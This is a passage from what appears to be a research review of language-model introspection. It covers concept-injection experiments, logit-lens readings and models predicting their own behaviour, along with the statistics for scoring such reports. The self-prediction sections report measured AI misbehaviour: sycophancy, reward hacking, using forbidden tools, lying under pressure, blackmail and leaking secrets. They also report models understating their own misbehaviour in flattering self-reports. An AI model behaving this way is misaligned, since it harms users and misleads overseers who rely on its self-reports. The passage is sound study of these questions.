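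Suppose a researcher injects "cats", "bread", "love" or "fear" equally often and asks the model which it was.

| What the model does | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the right concept | 100% | 2 bits |
| Always swaps "cats" with "bread" and "love" with "fear" | 0% | 2 bits |
| Always says "cats" | 25% | 0 bits |
| Is right half the time and otherwise picks a wrong concept at random | 50% | 0.21 bits |

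In the second row, only four combinations of concept and answer occur, each in a quarter of the trials. If the answers were unrelated to the concepts, each combination would occur in 1/16 of the trials. Each ratio is therefore 4, with a base-2 logarithm of 2, and the total is 2 bits. The model is never right, but anyone who knows about the swap can recover the concept from its answer every time.

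Mutual information is never negative, so it can't show whether a report is reversed. Small samples also inflate it. With nine concepts and 100 trials for each, a model that guesses at random will appear to give about 0.05 bits of information on average. With ten trials for each, it will appear to give about 0.5 bits.

### An injection that ends before the question

In most of the experiments described so far, the injection continued while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped it before they asked the model about it. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers, which stores intermediate results for each token so that later tokens can use them. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They then removed the vector, kept the stored results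 and asked about the injection. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could not have noticed an odd word in its own output.

Instead of sampling answers, the researchers started the model's reply with "The answer is" and read the probability that the next token would be "yes", or P(yes). They did this for nine concepts, with ten versions of each vector, under 24 conditions, which paired four questions with six background documents. One question truthfully described an injection into the activations. Another falsely claimed that the researchers had fine-tuned the model, a third asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, and the last used poetic language about echoes.

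With the truthful question, the most effective document explained how earlier internal states can reach later computation and included the abstract of Lindsey's study.

| Background document | P(yes), no injection | P(yes), injection | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| Explanation of how introspection could work | 0.8% | 39.9% | 0.39 |

A researcher sampling answers would need about 39,000 with an injection and as many without one to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between 0.2% and 0.3%. Reading the probability directly takes one pass through the model per trial.

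What a researcher reads also affects how much they learn. Suppose every trial with the explanatory document had exactly the average probabilities above, and half the trials had an injection.

| What the researcher reads | No injection | Injection | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely answer | "No" | "No" | 0 bits |
| One sampled answer | "Yes" in 0.8% of trials | "Yes" in 39.9% of trials | 0.21 bits |
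| The probability of "yes" | 0.8% | 39.9% | 1 bit |

Real probabilities vary between concepts, so the actual contrast would be less extreme. But a model can clearly respond to an injection even if its most likely answer is always "no". A sampled answer carries 0.21 bits, the same as in the invented experiment with 10 hits and 60 false alarms per 100 trials. That model was right 25% of the time and Qwen would be right 70%, but a single answer from either is equally informative to someone who knows the model's record.

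With the explanatory document, the false question about fine-tuning detected injections with a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of 84%, compared with 70% for the truthful question. A "yes" to the false question was good evidence of an injection, but the answer was wrong because nobody had fine-tuned the model. The vague question reached 68% without a document and 84% with a page of meaningless Latin filler. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could answer the vague question because the concept is still active, without noticing anything about its own state.

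They also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. These raised P(yes) by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors in the same 16 conditions. Answers to factual questions barely changed under the truthful wording, but answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. In several conditions, they shifted more than answers to the question about injection did.

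### Which concept it was

In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list. They shuffled the list, so a vector that merely made the word "love" more likely would not produce the right number. They read the probabilities of the digits, left out the "no injection" option, and calculated the mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts.

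The best of the 24 conditions combined the poetic question with a text about the history of introspection in human psychology. It gave 1.66 bits out of a possible log₂ 9 = 3.17, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely concepts. With the truthful question, the explanatory document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits.

In the 1.05-bit condition, the model gave the right concept an average probability of only 30%. If it had been equally accurate for all nine concepts and had spread its errors evenly, that accuracy would imply 0.18 bits. The rest of the 1.05 bits comes from differences between the concepts and patterns in the errors. The model identified "programming" in 99.7% of cases and "truth" in 95.6%, but it also often chose them when another concept was injected. It chose "death" in 10.7% of all cases, but in only 5.9% of cases where "death" was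 injected. The answer "death" therefore lowers the chance that the concept was "death" from 11% to 6%. When "fear" was injected, the model chose "death" more often than "fear".

Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, but report a correlation of 0.68 across conditions between identification and detection sensitivity. However, they define sensitivity as the probability that the model says "yes" after an injection, which can be high just because the model says "yes" to everything. Identification was best in a condition where detection was at chance. Two larger models showed no significant correlation.

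### Reading the answer layer by layer

After its last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to get a logit for every token. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers, as if the model stopped there. This gives a provisional P(yes) at each one.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, P(yes) began to differ between injected and sham trials at about layer 48, well after the last injected layer. The gap was largest around layers 58 to 62, where P(yes) approached 100% after an injection, and it shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the concept followed a similar pattern across layers. The 1.66 bits were measured at layer 62, so a user who saw only the final answer would get less information.

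Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of P(yes) to P(no) in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in sham trials, before late layers suppressed it. Injection lowered this ratio on plain factual questions with the answer "no", so a general push towards "yes" does not explain the result.

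A high P(yes) in the middle of a model may not be an answer that later layers overrule, because the matrix is suited to the last layer and earlier layers may use the same directions for something else. Interventions provide stronger evidence. As described above, Gemma 3 27B has components that promote "no" by default, and an injection can suppress them. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* found a comparable separation of functions in three other model families. One small group of attention heads, which move information between tokens, influences whether the model reports any change, and another distinguishes the possible positions of the change.

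Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three reasons for the loss in the last layers, though they did not test any of them directly. Developers may have trained the model not to claim unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in its training text, or it may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar.

### When an injection makes "yes" less likely

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had a P(yes) of 47% without an injection when given the truthful question and a poetic text about attention, and injecting a concept lowered it. The worst balanced accuracy for this question was 42%, which would mean P(yes) fell to about 31% if that figure belongs to the poetic text.

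The explanatory document that had helped Qwen lowered Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. With the document, its false alarm rate was 97%, which implies a hit rate of about 73%, so its Peirce score fell from 0.50 to −0.24. If half of the trials had an injection, a "no" from the model after reading the document would mean a 90% chance that there had been one.

Sridharan's proposal that injection pushes the odds between "yes" and "no" toward even would explain the Llama result, since 73% is closer to 50% than 97% is. It does not explain why Qwen's P(yes) fell from 47%, which was already close to even.

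Training can also reverse the sign. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports a Peirce score of −0.115 for OLMo-3.1-32B after its developers fine-tuned it on example replies. The score rose to +0.098 after the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. When the researchers ran their own version of this stage, the score was +0.144 with the normal preferences and −0.218 with the preferences swapped.

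Random answers would be right half the time, however often the model said "yes", so if balanced accuracy stays below 50% over many trials, the answers must depend on the truth. Someone who knows that Llama's answers are reversed after the explanation can take the opposite of each answer and be right 62% of the time.

When the meaning of a model's answer reverses with the kind of prompt, a user needs to know which kind the model received to get the information in the answer. Suppose one kind of prompt gives a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%, and another gives a hit rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 75%. A user who knows which kind the model received gets 0.19 bits from each answer. If the user doesn't know and both kinds are equally common, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are both 50%, and the answer carries no information.

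A researcher also cannot choose the sign after seeing the results and then score the same trials. A model that answers at random in 50 injected and 50 sham trials will have a Peirce score that is, on average, about 0.08 above or below zero. Choosing the favourable sign afterwards would make this noise look like skill. The sign has to come from earlier trials with the same model and a similar prompt.

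### Ferrara's test of eight smaller models

Ferrara tested eight open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and concluded that none could report changes to its own computation. Ferrara gave the models questions from twelve standard benchmarks while altering the residual stream at layer 16, then asked them whether anything had changed and how confident they were.

Ferrara compared the altered trials with three controls:

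- **Sham trials** contained the same questions but no alteration.
- **Impact-matched random changes** added a random vector, adjusted to disturb the model's next-token probabilities as much as the targeted change did. A random vector of the same length usually disturbs a model less, so matching only the length makes the control too easy to beat.
- **A text-only observer**, a second copy of the model, saw the visible text but had no access to the altered activations. A report that does no better than this observer gives no sign of privileged access.

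The study only partly achieved these controls. For Qwen2.5-7B, the random change caused a disturbance of 0.231, close to the target of 0.234. For Mistral-7B it was about 40% too strong, and for the other six models Ferrara used random vectors of a fixed length. The observer was the weakest of three planned versions. In the main test it saw only the benchmark question, because the models reported on the change before answering that question.

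The largest experiment produced 11,216 pairs of one altered and one sham trial in which both replies were readable, all from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The AUROC was 0.5007, practically at chance. The experiment with all eight models had only 508 such pairs, between 10 and 94 per model. Its pooled d-prime was 0.00, but some individual models could still have modest skill. Phi-4, for example, had 88 pairs and a Peirce score of about −0.02, but a true score of around 0.1 could produce that result by chance.

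In a third experiment on three models, Ferrara altered single attention heads and individual learned features as well as the residual stream, at layers 8 to 31. The AUROC was 0.504, where 0.5 is chance. When asked where the change was, the models declined to name a layer in 967 of 1,184 altered trials.

The random changes complicate the conclusion. The table shows how often three of the models reported a change in the eight-model experiment.

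| Model | Sham | Targeted change | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.5% | 94.9% | 100% |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.5% | 6.7% | 38.0% |

Comparing the random changes with the sham trials gives GLM-4-9B a Peirce score of about 0.33, similar to Gemma 3 27B's 0.38 in the concept injection experiments. Ferrara interprets the higher rates as a reaction to disturbance, not as access to the altered object, which is a reasonable objection to calling the reports introspective. But the question was whether anything had changed, so "yes" was also correct for random changes. GLM's reports were therefore informative about some alterations, and Ferrara's null result applies to the targeted ones.

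### A bound instead of a failure to find an effect

A result may fail to reach statistical significance only because the experiment was small. Suppose a model says "yes" in 9 of 20 altered trials and 7 of 20 sham trials. The Peirce score is 0.10 and the difference is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.40. The model could be guessing, or twice as good as Claude Opus 4.1 was in Lindsey's main test.

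An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. The researcher picks a margin δ and tests two hypotheses: that the AUROC is at least 0.5 + δ, and that it is at most 0.5 − δ. If the data reject both, the true value lies within the margin. Ferrara did not fix δ in advance, but calculated the smallest margin that the data support. For an estimate slightly above 0.5, this is

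δ = (estimate − 0.5) + z × standard error,

where z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level. The result was 0.11 percentage points of AUROC at the 5% level and 0.15 points at the 0.01% level.

The same data also differ significantly from chance, since the 95% interval for d-prime (0.0017 to 0.0062) excludes zero. This is compatible with the equivalence test because, with thousands of trials, an effect can be statistically detectable and still be far too small to use. An AUROC of 0.5007 means the reports correctly order less than one more pair per thousand than chance would.

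The bound is narrow partly because the answers hardly varied. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always reported no change, and Mistral-7B nearly always reported one. If both models had chosen between the two answers at random with equal probability, the same number of independent pairs would have given a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points, more than ten times the one Ferrara's bounds imply.

### Replies that nobody can score

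The models often failed to reply in the required data format. Qwen2.5-0.5B produced unreadable replies in more than 80% of trials, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B often used up its word allowance on reasoning. Ferrara excluded a ninth model, Qwen3-14B, because only 5 of its 384 replies were readable.

The main analysis drops a pair if either reply is unreadable. In the experiment with three models, 14.4% of replies were unreadable after a targeted change, compared with 11.1% in sham trials. Because unreadable replies were more common after a targeted change, the remaining pairs are a selected sample, which could bias the results.

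As a check, Ferrara counted unreadable replies as containing no report of a change. In the largest experiment, this moved d-prime from +0.004 to −0.122, because the altered trials had more unreadable replies and so fewer reports of a change. If about three in ten replies were "yes", as the mix of the two models suggests, the AUROC is roughly 0.48, about two percentage points below chance and far outside the 0.15-point bound. The bound therefore applies only to pairs in which both replies were readable.

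Mutual information can be calculated with "unreadable" as a third kind of reply alongside "yes" and "no", so there is no need to choose how to score unreadable replies. With failure rates of 14.4% and 11.1%, knowing whether a reply is readable gives about 0.002 bits of information. This is useless for monitoring, but more than the readable answers gave in the largest experiment.

### A trace in the activations and in the confidence

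Ferrara used two checks to rule out the possibility that the alterations were too weak or the scoring too crude. The first was a probe trained to tell altered trials from sham ones. At layer 16, it correctly classified 95.8% of held-out cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B. At later layers it made no errors, though with 48 test cases the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

The other check was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara had fine-tuned to report alterations, following *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025). The model answered correctly in all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials, and the random vectors used were ones it had not seen in training. Its d-prime of 5.15 is the highest that 100 trials of each kind can produce under Ferrara's correction for perfect scores. This shows that the scoring can detect accurate reports and that a model of this size can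 learn to give them.

The probes are weaker evidence that the untrained models could have answered correctly. They averaged activations over the whole prompt, whereas a model forms its answer at the last token. A probe can also find traces that the model has never learned to use. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences and trained a probe on the last token's activations to identify which one. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in training, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

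In Ferrara's study, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in every trial with a readable reply, 94 altered and 96 sham, so its yes/no answer gave no information about whether a trial was altered. But its average stated confidence in that answer was lower in the altered trials (62%) than in the sham trials (86%). Confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723).

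The answer and the confidence together imply a probability that something changed. "No" with 62% confidence implies 38%, and "no" with 86% confidence implies 14%. Both are too low when half of the trials are altered, but they differ in the right direction, which the "no" answers alone would not show.

Qwen was the best of eight models on this measure, and Ferrara did not correct for this selection. The comparison also uses only sham trials. An alteration might lower the model's confidence in any answer, so lower confidence does not show that the model detected a change.

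### Why other experiments found a signal

Ferrara's models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.1 or Qwen3-235B, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the eight, Llama 3.1 8B, did well in a different test. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. It also identified the more strongly altered of two sentences up to 83% of the time. Its yes/no answers, however, were uninformative, because injection shifted its answers to unrelated factual questions by the same amount.

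Accuracy depended heavily on which layer was altered. Llama could locate injections in the first few layers, but it was at chance beyond layer 8. Ferrara altered this model only at layer 16, so the two studies agree. Rubin and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo 3 32B. At the same relative injection strength, it named the right sentence 89.6% of the time when the injection was at layer 0 and 37.7% at layer 6. A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence about what a model can report in general.

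The model's answer also depends on the kind and strength of the change. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for a whole sentence at every layer, either by setting random ones to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise. They tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters and took the most likely next token as the answer. When nothing had changed, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strength that still left the models able to answer simple questions, most said "yes" to at least 66% of the dropout trials and 96% of the noise trials. Olmo3.1-32B rarely said "yes", although it was very good at picking the disturbed sentence out of two, so again its yes/no answers didn't reflect information that a different question revealed.

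Prompt wording can change the result for a single model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 55% for the same model without a background document and 79% to 94% with one, even when the document was irrelevant. The reply format can also matter: in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, requiring a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3-235B. Ferrara's models had to use a rigid format and always gave their most likely reply, so a rise in P(yes) from 1% to 40% would have left every answer at "no".

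Singh and colleagues tested whether models could detect concepts injected into their activations, and added trials in which only the prompt was changed, to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections with very few false alarms in ordinary sham trials, often reported an injection in the prompt-only trials too. Even when they could choose between a change to the prompt, a change to the activations and no change, they could not tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Their "yes" answers were informative about whether something was unusual, but were less specific to injections than the ordinary sham trials had suggested.

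Fornasiere and colleagues also asked models which disturbance they had received, and the names of the options determined whether an informative answer was correct. At the highest strengths, Qwen3-32B answered "noise" in 14.5% of noise trials and 1% of dropout trials. It missed most of the noise trials, but if both kinds of trial were equally common, 94% of its "noise" answers would be correct. When the researchers renamed the options "masking" and "jitter", it identified 86.7% of the noise trials correctly.

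## Predicting one's own behaviour in nine evaluations

A behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees occurs at some rate, unlike an injected concept, which is either present or absent. Researchers therefore have to check a model's predictions about its own behaviour by comparing the predicted rate with the observed one. Meteorologists score temperature forecasts in the same way, and their method again separates informative predictions from correct ones.

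### Splitting the mean squared error

Suppose a model predicts a rate pᵢ for each of several conditions, such as exam subjects, and researchers then measure the actual rates yᵢ. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)². Someone who predicted the average measured rate every time would have an MSE equal to the variance of the measured rates, s_y². The skill score compares the model with this person:

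skill = 1 − MSE / s_y²

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions that are worse than the constant average score below 0.

Let p̄ and ȳ be the average predicted and measured rates, s_p and s_y their standard deviations, and r the correlation between them. Expanding the square gives

MSE = (p̄ − ȳ)² + s_p² + s_y² − 2r s_p s_y.

Dividing by s_y² and completing the square gives the split that Murphy published in 1988:

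skill = r² − (r − s_p/s_y)² − ((p̄ − ȳ)/s_y)².

The squared correlation measures how closely the measured rates follow a straight line when plotted against the predictions. The middle term penalizes predictions that vary too much or too little, and the last term penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average. The climate software climpred uses the same formula. In economics, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) similarly divided the squared error into mean, slope and residual components, according to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026).

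Suppose the measured rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the model's predictions average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between the predictions and the measured rates is 0.5. The table compares these predictions with three variations.

| Predictions | r² | Spread penalty | Bias penalty | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
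| 10 points added to each | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No bias, but same spread as the truth | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| No bias, but order reversed (r = −0.5) | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |

The original predictions are much worse than always saying 40%, but a user who knows about the bias can add 10 points to each and beat that constant. The predictions have half the spread of the true values, which is the right amount here. A predictor with weak evidence should stay close to the average, so the ideal spread is r × s_y, or exactly 5 points. *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, the World Meteorological Organization's rules for scoring seasonal forecasts, likewise notes that unbiased forecasts that vary as much as the weather need a correlation above about 0.5 to beat the long-term average.

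Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, point out that the error left after the best linear recalibration depends only on the correlation and the spread of the true values. The skill after recalibration is r², the squared correlation. They call this potential skill, to distinguish it from the actual skill of the raw forecasts. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, interpreted r² in the same way. Like AUROC, a correlation can miss information if the relationship rises and then falls.

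### How the researchers tested self-prediction

Blandfort and Pawar measured rates of behaviour in nine evaluations and had each model predict its own rates. They tested six small or medium-sized models, and tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. The last three columns below show the average correlation between measured rates and three kinds of prediction.

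| Evaluation | Behaviour | Conditions | Self-report from a description | Self-prediction from the exact items | Other models' average behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Favouring some demographic groups in decisions | 33 | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.46 |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 23 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.83 |
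| Sycophancy | Abandoning correct answers after pushback | 23 | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 23 | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.89 |
| τ² policy | Making forbidden changes to airline bookings | 7 | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 |
| τ² transfer | Handing a customer over to a human | 7 | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 9 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.73 |
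| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | 24 | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.30 |

The study compared fifteen prediction methods. Some questions gave the model only a description of the situation, while others added its measured rates in other conditions or the exact items on which it would be scored. Matching questions asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. Other methods used a separate model as an analyst, ran the model on newly generated scenarios, or used only data from other models.

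The researchers chose the settings for each method on the development data and wrote down their main claims. They then scored the rest of the data, the frozen test split, only once. Of 13 claims, nine held as written, one held partly and three failed. In the development data, models' answers seemed to fit their own behaviour especially well on PropensityBench and Capability, but this apparent self-knowledge disappeared on the test split in both cases.

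### Noise ceilings

Measured rates are estimates. Suppose a model's true rates vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 10 points around 50%, and researchers estimate each rate from 20 questions. Sampling error adds a standard deviation of about 11 points, so even predictions that matched every true rate would have a correlation of only about 0.67 with the measured rates. This maximum is called the noise ceiling.

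Blandfort and Pawar estimated the noise ceiling for each combination of model and evaluation by simulating 300 pairs of repeated measurements and taking the square root of the correlation between the repeats. They dropped combinations with a ceiling below 0.71, because below that level noise exceeds real variation.

They excluded 15 of the 108 combinations. Six were too noisy, and in the other nine the model never showed the behaviour. For instance, neither version of GPT-5.5 misbehaved in any of the 24 agentic misalignment conditions, with 20 samples of each. A prediction of 0% would have been correct, but there was no difference between conditions to predict.

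### Self-reports compared with generic answers

The table gives averages over the remaining 93 combinations. A negative bias means that the predictions were too low.

| Prediction | Correlation | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| About itself, from a description | +0.04 | 25 points | −19 points |
| About AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | 27 points | −7 points |
| About itself, from the exact items | +0.24 | 23 points | −9 points |
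| About AI agents in general, from the exact items | +0.28 | 24 points | −2 points |
| Other models about themselves, from the exact items, averaged | +0.35 | 22 points | −8 points |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 | 18 points | −1 point |

Direct self-reports gave almost no information about the conditions in which a model would misbehave more often. Seeing the exact items helped, but the correlation was still only 0.24, which would reduce the squared error by about 6% even after ideal recalibration. Noise in the measured rates doesn't explain the low figure, since the median correlation was 27% of the highest value possible given that noise. The models' predictions were also stable when the researchers repeated the questions.

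When the model saw the items, asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you" made no clear difference. The correlation for self-predictions was 0.03 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. So self-predictions are probably at most slightly better than generic ones.

The average of other models' answers about themselves correlated better with a model's behaviour (+0.35) than the model's own answers did, but this comparison favours the others because averaging cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's answers at a time. These correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models. Averaging could therefore account for most of the others' lead. The difference of 0.02 is still very small for answers that are supposed to be about the model giving them.

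The +0.53 isn't a target that self-reports should necessarily reach, because it comes from measuring other models in the same conditions. Blandfort and Pawar used it to estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own. If r_pool is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share of the reliable variation is

1 − (r_pool / c)².

With r_pool = 0.6 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is 56%. The estimated share ranged from about 4% for Capability to 97% for τ² policy. A model can hardly show self-knowledge on Capability because much the same subjects are hard for all models. τ² policy leaves much more room for self-knowledge, but it has only seven conditions, so a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.4. DiscrimEval is a better test, with 33 conditions and an estimated share of 76%, although only seven of the twelve entries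 had reliable enough data. On DiscrimEval, self-predictions and generic predictions from the exact items both had a correlation of +0.26.

Models did not show an advantage in predicting their own behaviour when given their own record, either. When a model saw its measured rates in other conditions, its predictions for new ones had a correlation of +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached +0.28. Because Claude Sonnet 4 might just be better at reading records, the researchers also had six models read each other's. Predictions were about equally good whether a model read its own record (+0.24) or another's (+0.25).

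The frontier models' direct self-reports were no better than those of the smaller models, with a difference of +0.02. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible.

### Informative about AI models, but not about the speaker

A model's predictions of its own behaviour can correlate fairly strongly with that behaviour and still contain nothing specific to the model. Suppose models A and B make the same predictions and abandon correct answers at the following rates.

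| Subject | Model A | Model B | Both models' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| History | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Arithmetic | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The predictions have a correlation of 0.87 with both A's behaviour and B's. They correctly suggest that arithmetic is the safest subject, which would help a developer decide what to test first. But they do not show that A is worse at law and B at history, the only difference between the models, so the developer could swap the two models' answers without losing any information.

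Such answers are informative about a model's behaviour in the ordinary sense, because the model resembles other models. They are informative about what sets it apart only if they still predict its behaviour once the pattern it shares with other models is known. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with partial correlations, which remove whatever the other models' average already predicts. The partial correlation was +0.04 for direct self-reports, with an interval that includes zero, and +0.12 for self-predictions from the exact items, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20.

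That second figure is the study's best evidence that the answers contain information beyond the pool average. That information may not be self-knowledge, since a model may notice something about an item that affects AI models generally but that this pool's average doesn't capture. A more direct test used the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general. If asking about "you" drew on self-knowledge, that difference should be larger where the model's behaviour was further above the average. In four versions of the test, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to +0.05, and none was clearly different from zero.

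In one experiment, however, models asked to predict a different, named model's exam results from the exact questions gave answers that fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model partly works through the question, whichever model it is asked about. Its prediction would then draw on a kind of privileged information, but would not be a description of itself. The result comes from the development data, and a related advantage on Capability in that data later failed to replicate.

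### When every prediction is 0%

In the sycophancy evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would abandon 0% of its correct answers in all 23 subjects of the test split.

A correlation divides the covariance of two sets of numbers by the product of their standard deviations. If the predictions are all the same, the covariance and one of the standard deviations are zero, so the correlation is 0/0, which is undefined. Blandfort and Pawar count it as zero in their averages, which is reasonable because a constant prediction carries no information.

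The MSE skill score still works in this case. With no spread in the predictions, everything except the bias penalty drops out, so

skill = −((p̄ − ȳ)/s_y)².

If the measured rates averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the invented example, a model that answered 0% every time would have a skill of −16. Recalibration could raise its skill to at most 0, by replacing every answer with 40%.

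Llama did give varied predictions when it saw the actual questions and the user's objections. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.20 with its behaviour, while the average behaviour of the other models had a correlation of +0.37 with it. With 23 subjects, each figure has a standard error of about 0.2, so this one example is only weak evidence that the other models' average is the better predictor.

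On PropensityBench, all twelve entries predicted 0% in every condition when the question gave only a description. Three of them were right in the test split, where Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning never used a forbidden tool. The other nine used one in 42% of cases on average. A user who had only the predictions could not have told which models used forbidden tools.

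### Flattering answers

On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When given the exact items, the gap was 9 points. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the predictions. A general preference for low numbers would not explain both results.

Self-reports can be more flattering than answers about AI agents in general and still be more accurate. In the reward hacking evaluation, self-reports from a description were on average only 2 points too low, whereas the generic answers were 31 points too high. Across all the evaluations, generic answers had less bias because their errors in opposite directions partly cancelled, but their absolute errors were slightly larger. Switching to the generic question therefore removes most of the average understatement but does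 little to improve a developer's rough forecast for one condition.

The wording of the question seems to change the kind of answer a model gives. Models often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave exactly 0% when asked what "you" would do. The same models were more likely to estimate a frequency when asked about a typical AI assistant. In an experiment with the six smaller models, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the researchers changed only the subject of the question.

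Describing the behaviour more explicitly made the denials stronger. When the researchers explained that reward hacking meant choosing a wrong answer for points, Gemini's average prediction fell from 75% to 0% and DeepSeek's from 44% to 8%. A prompt that used slang and a reminder that models often do such things produced useful variation in one model's answers on PropensityBench, but it did not work on others.

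The averages exclude the nine combinations in which a model never misbehaved, but this explains little of the bias. If the models had predicted 0% in all nine, including them would reduce the average understatement of direct self-reports from 19 to about 17 points.

### Self-assessments that point the wrong way

Some models consistently rated themselves most resistant to sycophancy in the subjects where they gave in most often. This is the reversed case in the first table, where unbiased predictions have a skill of −0.75 but become useful when a user reverses their order.

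Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a user could learn in advance whether a model's predictions correlate positively or negatively with its behaviour. They determined the sign of the correlation from some groups of conditions and applied it to others. One method showed models two sycophancy situations with their exact items and asked in which they would be more likely to give in. Learning the sign raised this method's average correlation from +0.23 to +0.35.

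The same procedure lowered the overall average for most methods, because most predictions already had the right sign and the procedure sometimes learned the wrong one from a small sample. It is therefore worth checking whether a particular model's predictions of a particular behaviour are reversed, rather than assuming that they are.

### Training changes the behaviour being predicted

Models might describe themselves better if developers trained them on records of their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, using a large collection of yes/no questions about opinions and conduct. They showed each model sample questions of one type and trained it to state how often it answered "yes" to questions of that type.

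The researchers then tested predictions of the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". Raw "yes" rates are similar across models but the gaps differ, so general knowledge of AI models helps little in predicting them. The researchers measured the gap again after training, because training could have changed it.

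| Model | Correlation before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour on question types they had not seen in training. But the training also changed that behaviour, so the record of it was out of date as soon as the training ended. A developer could measure the behaviour again and repeat the training in the hope that behaviour and description eventually agree, but each round may change the behaviour again.

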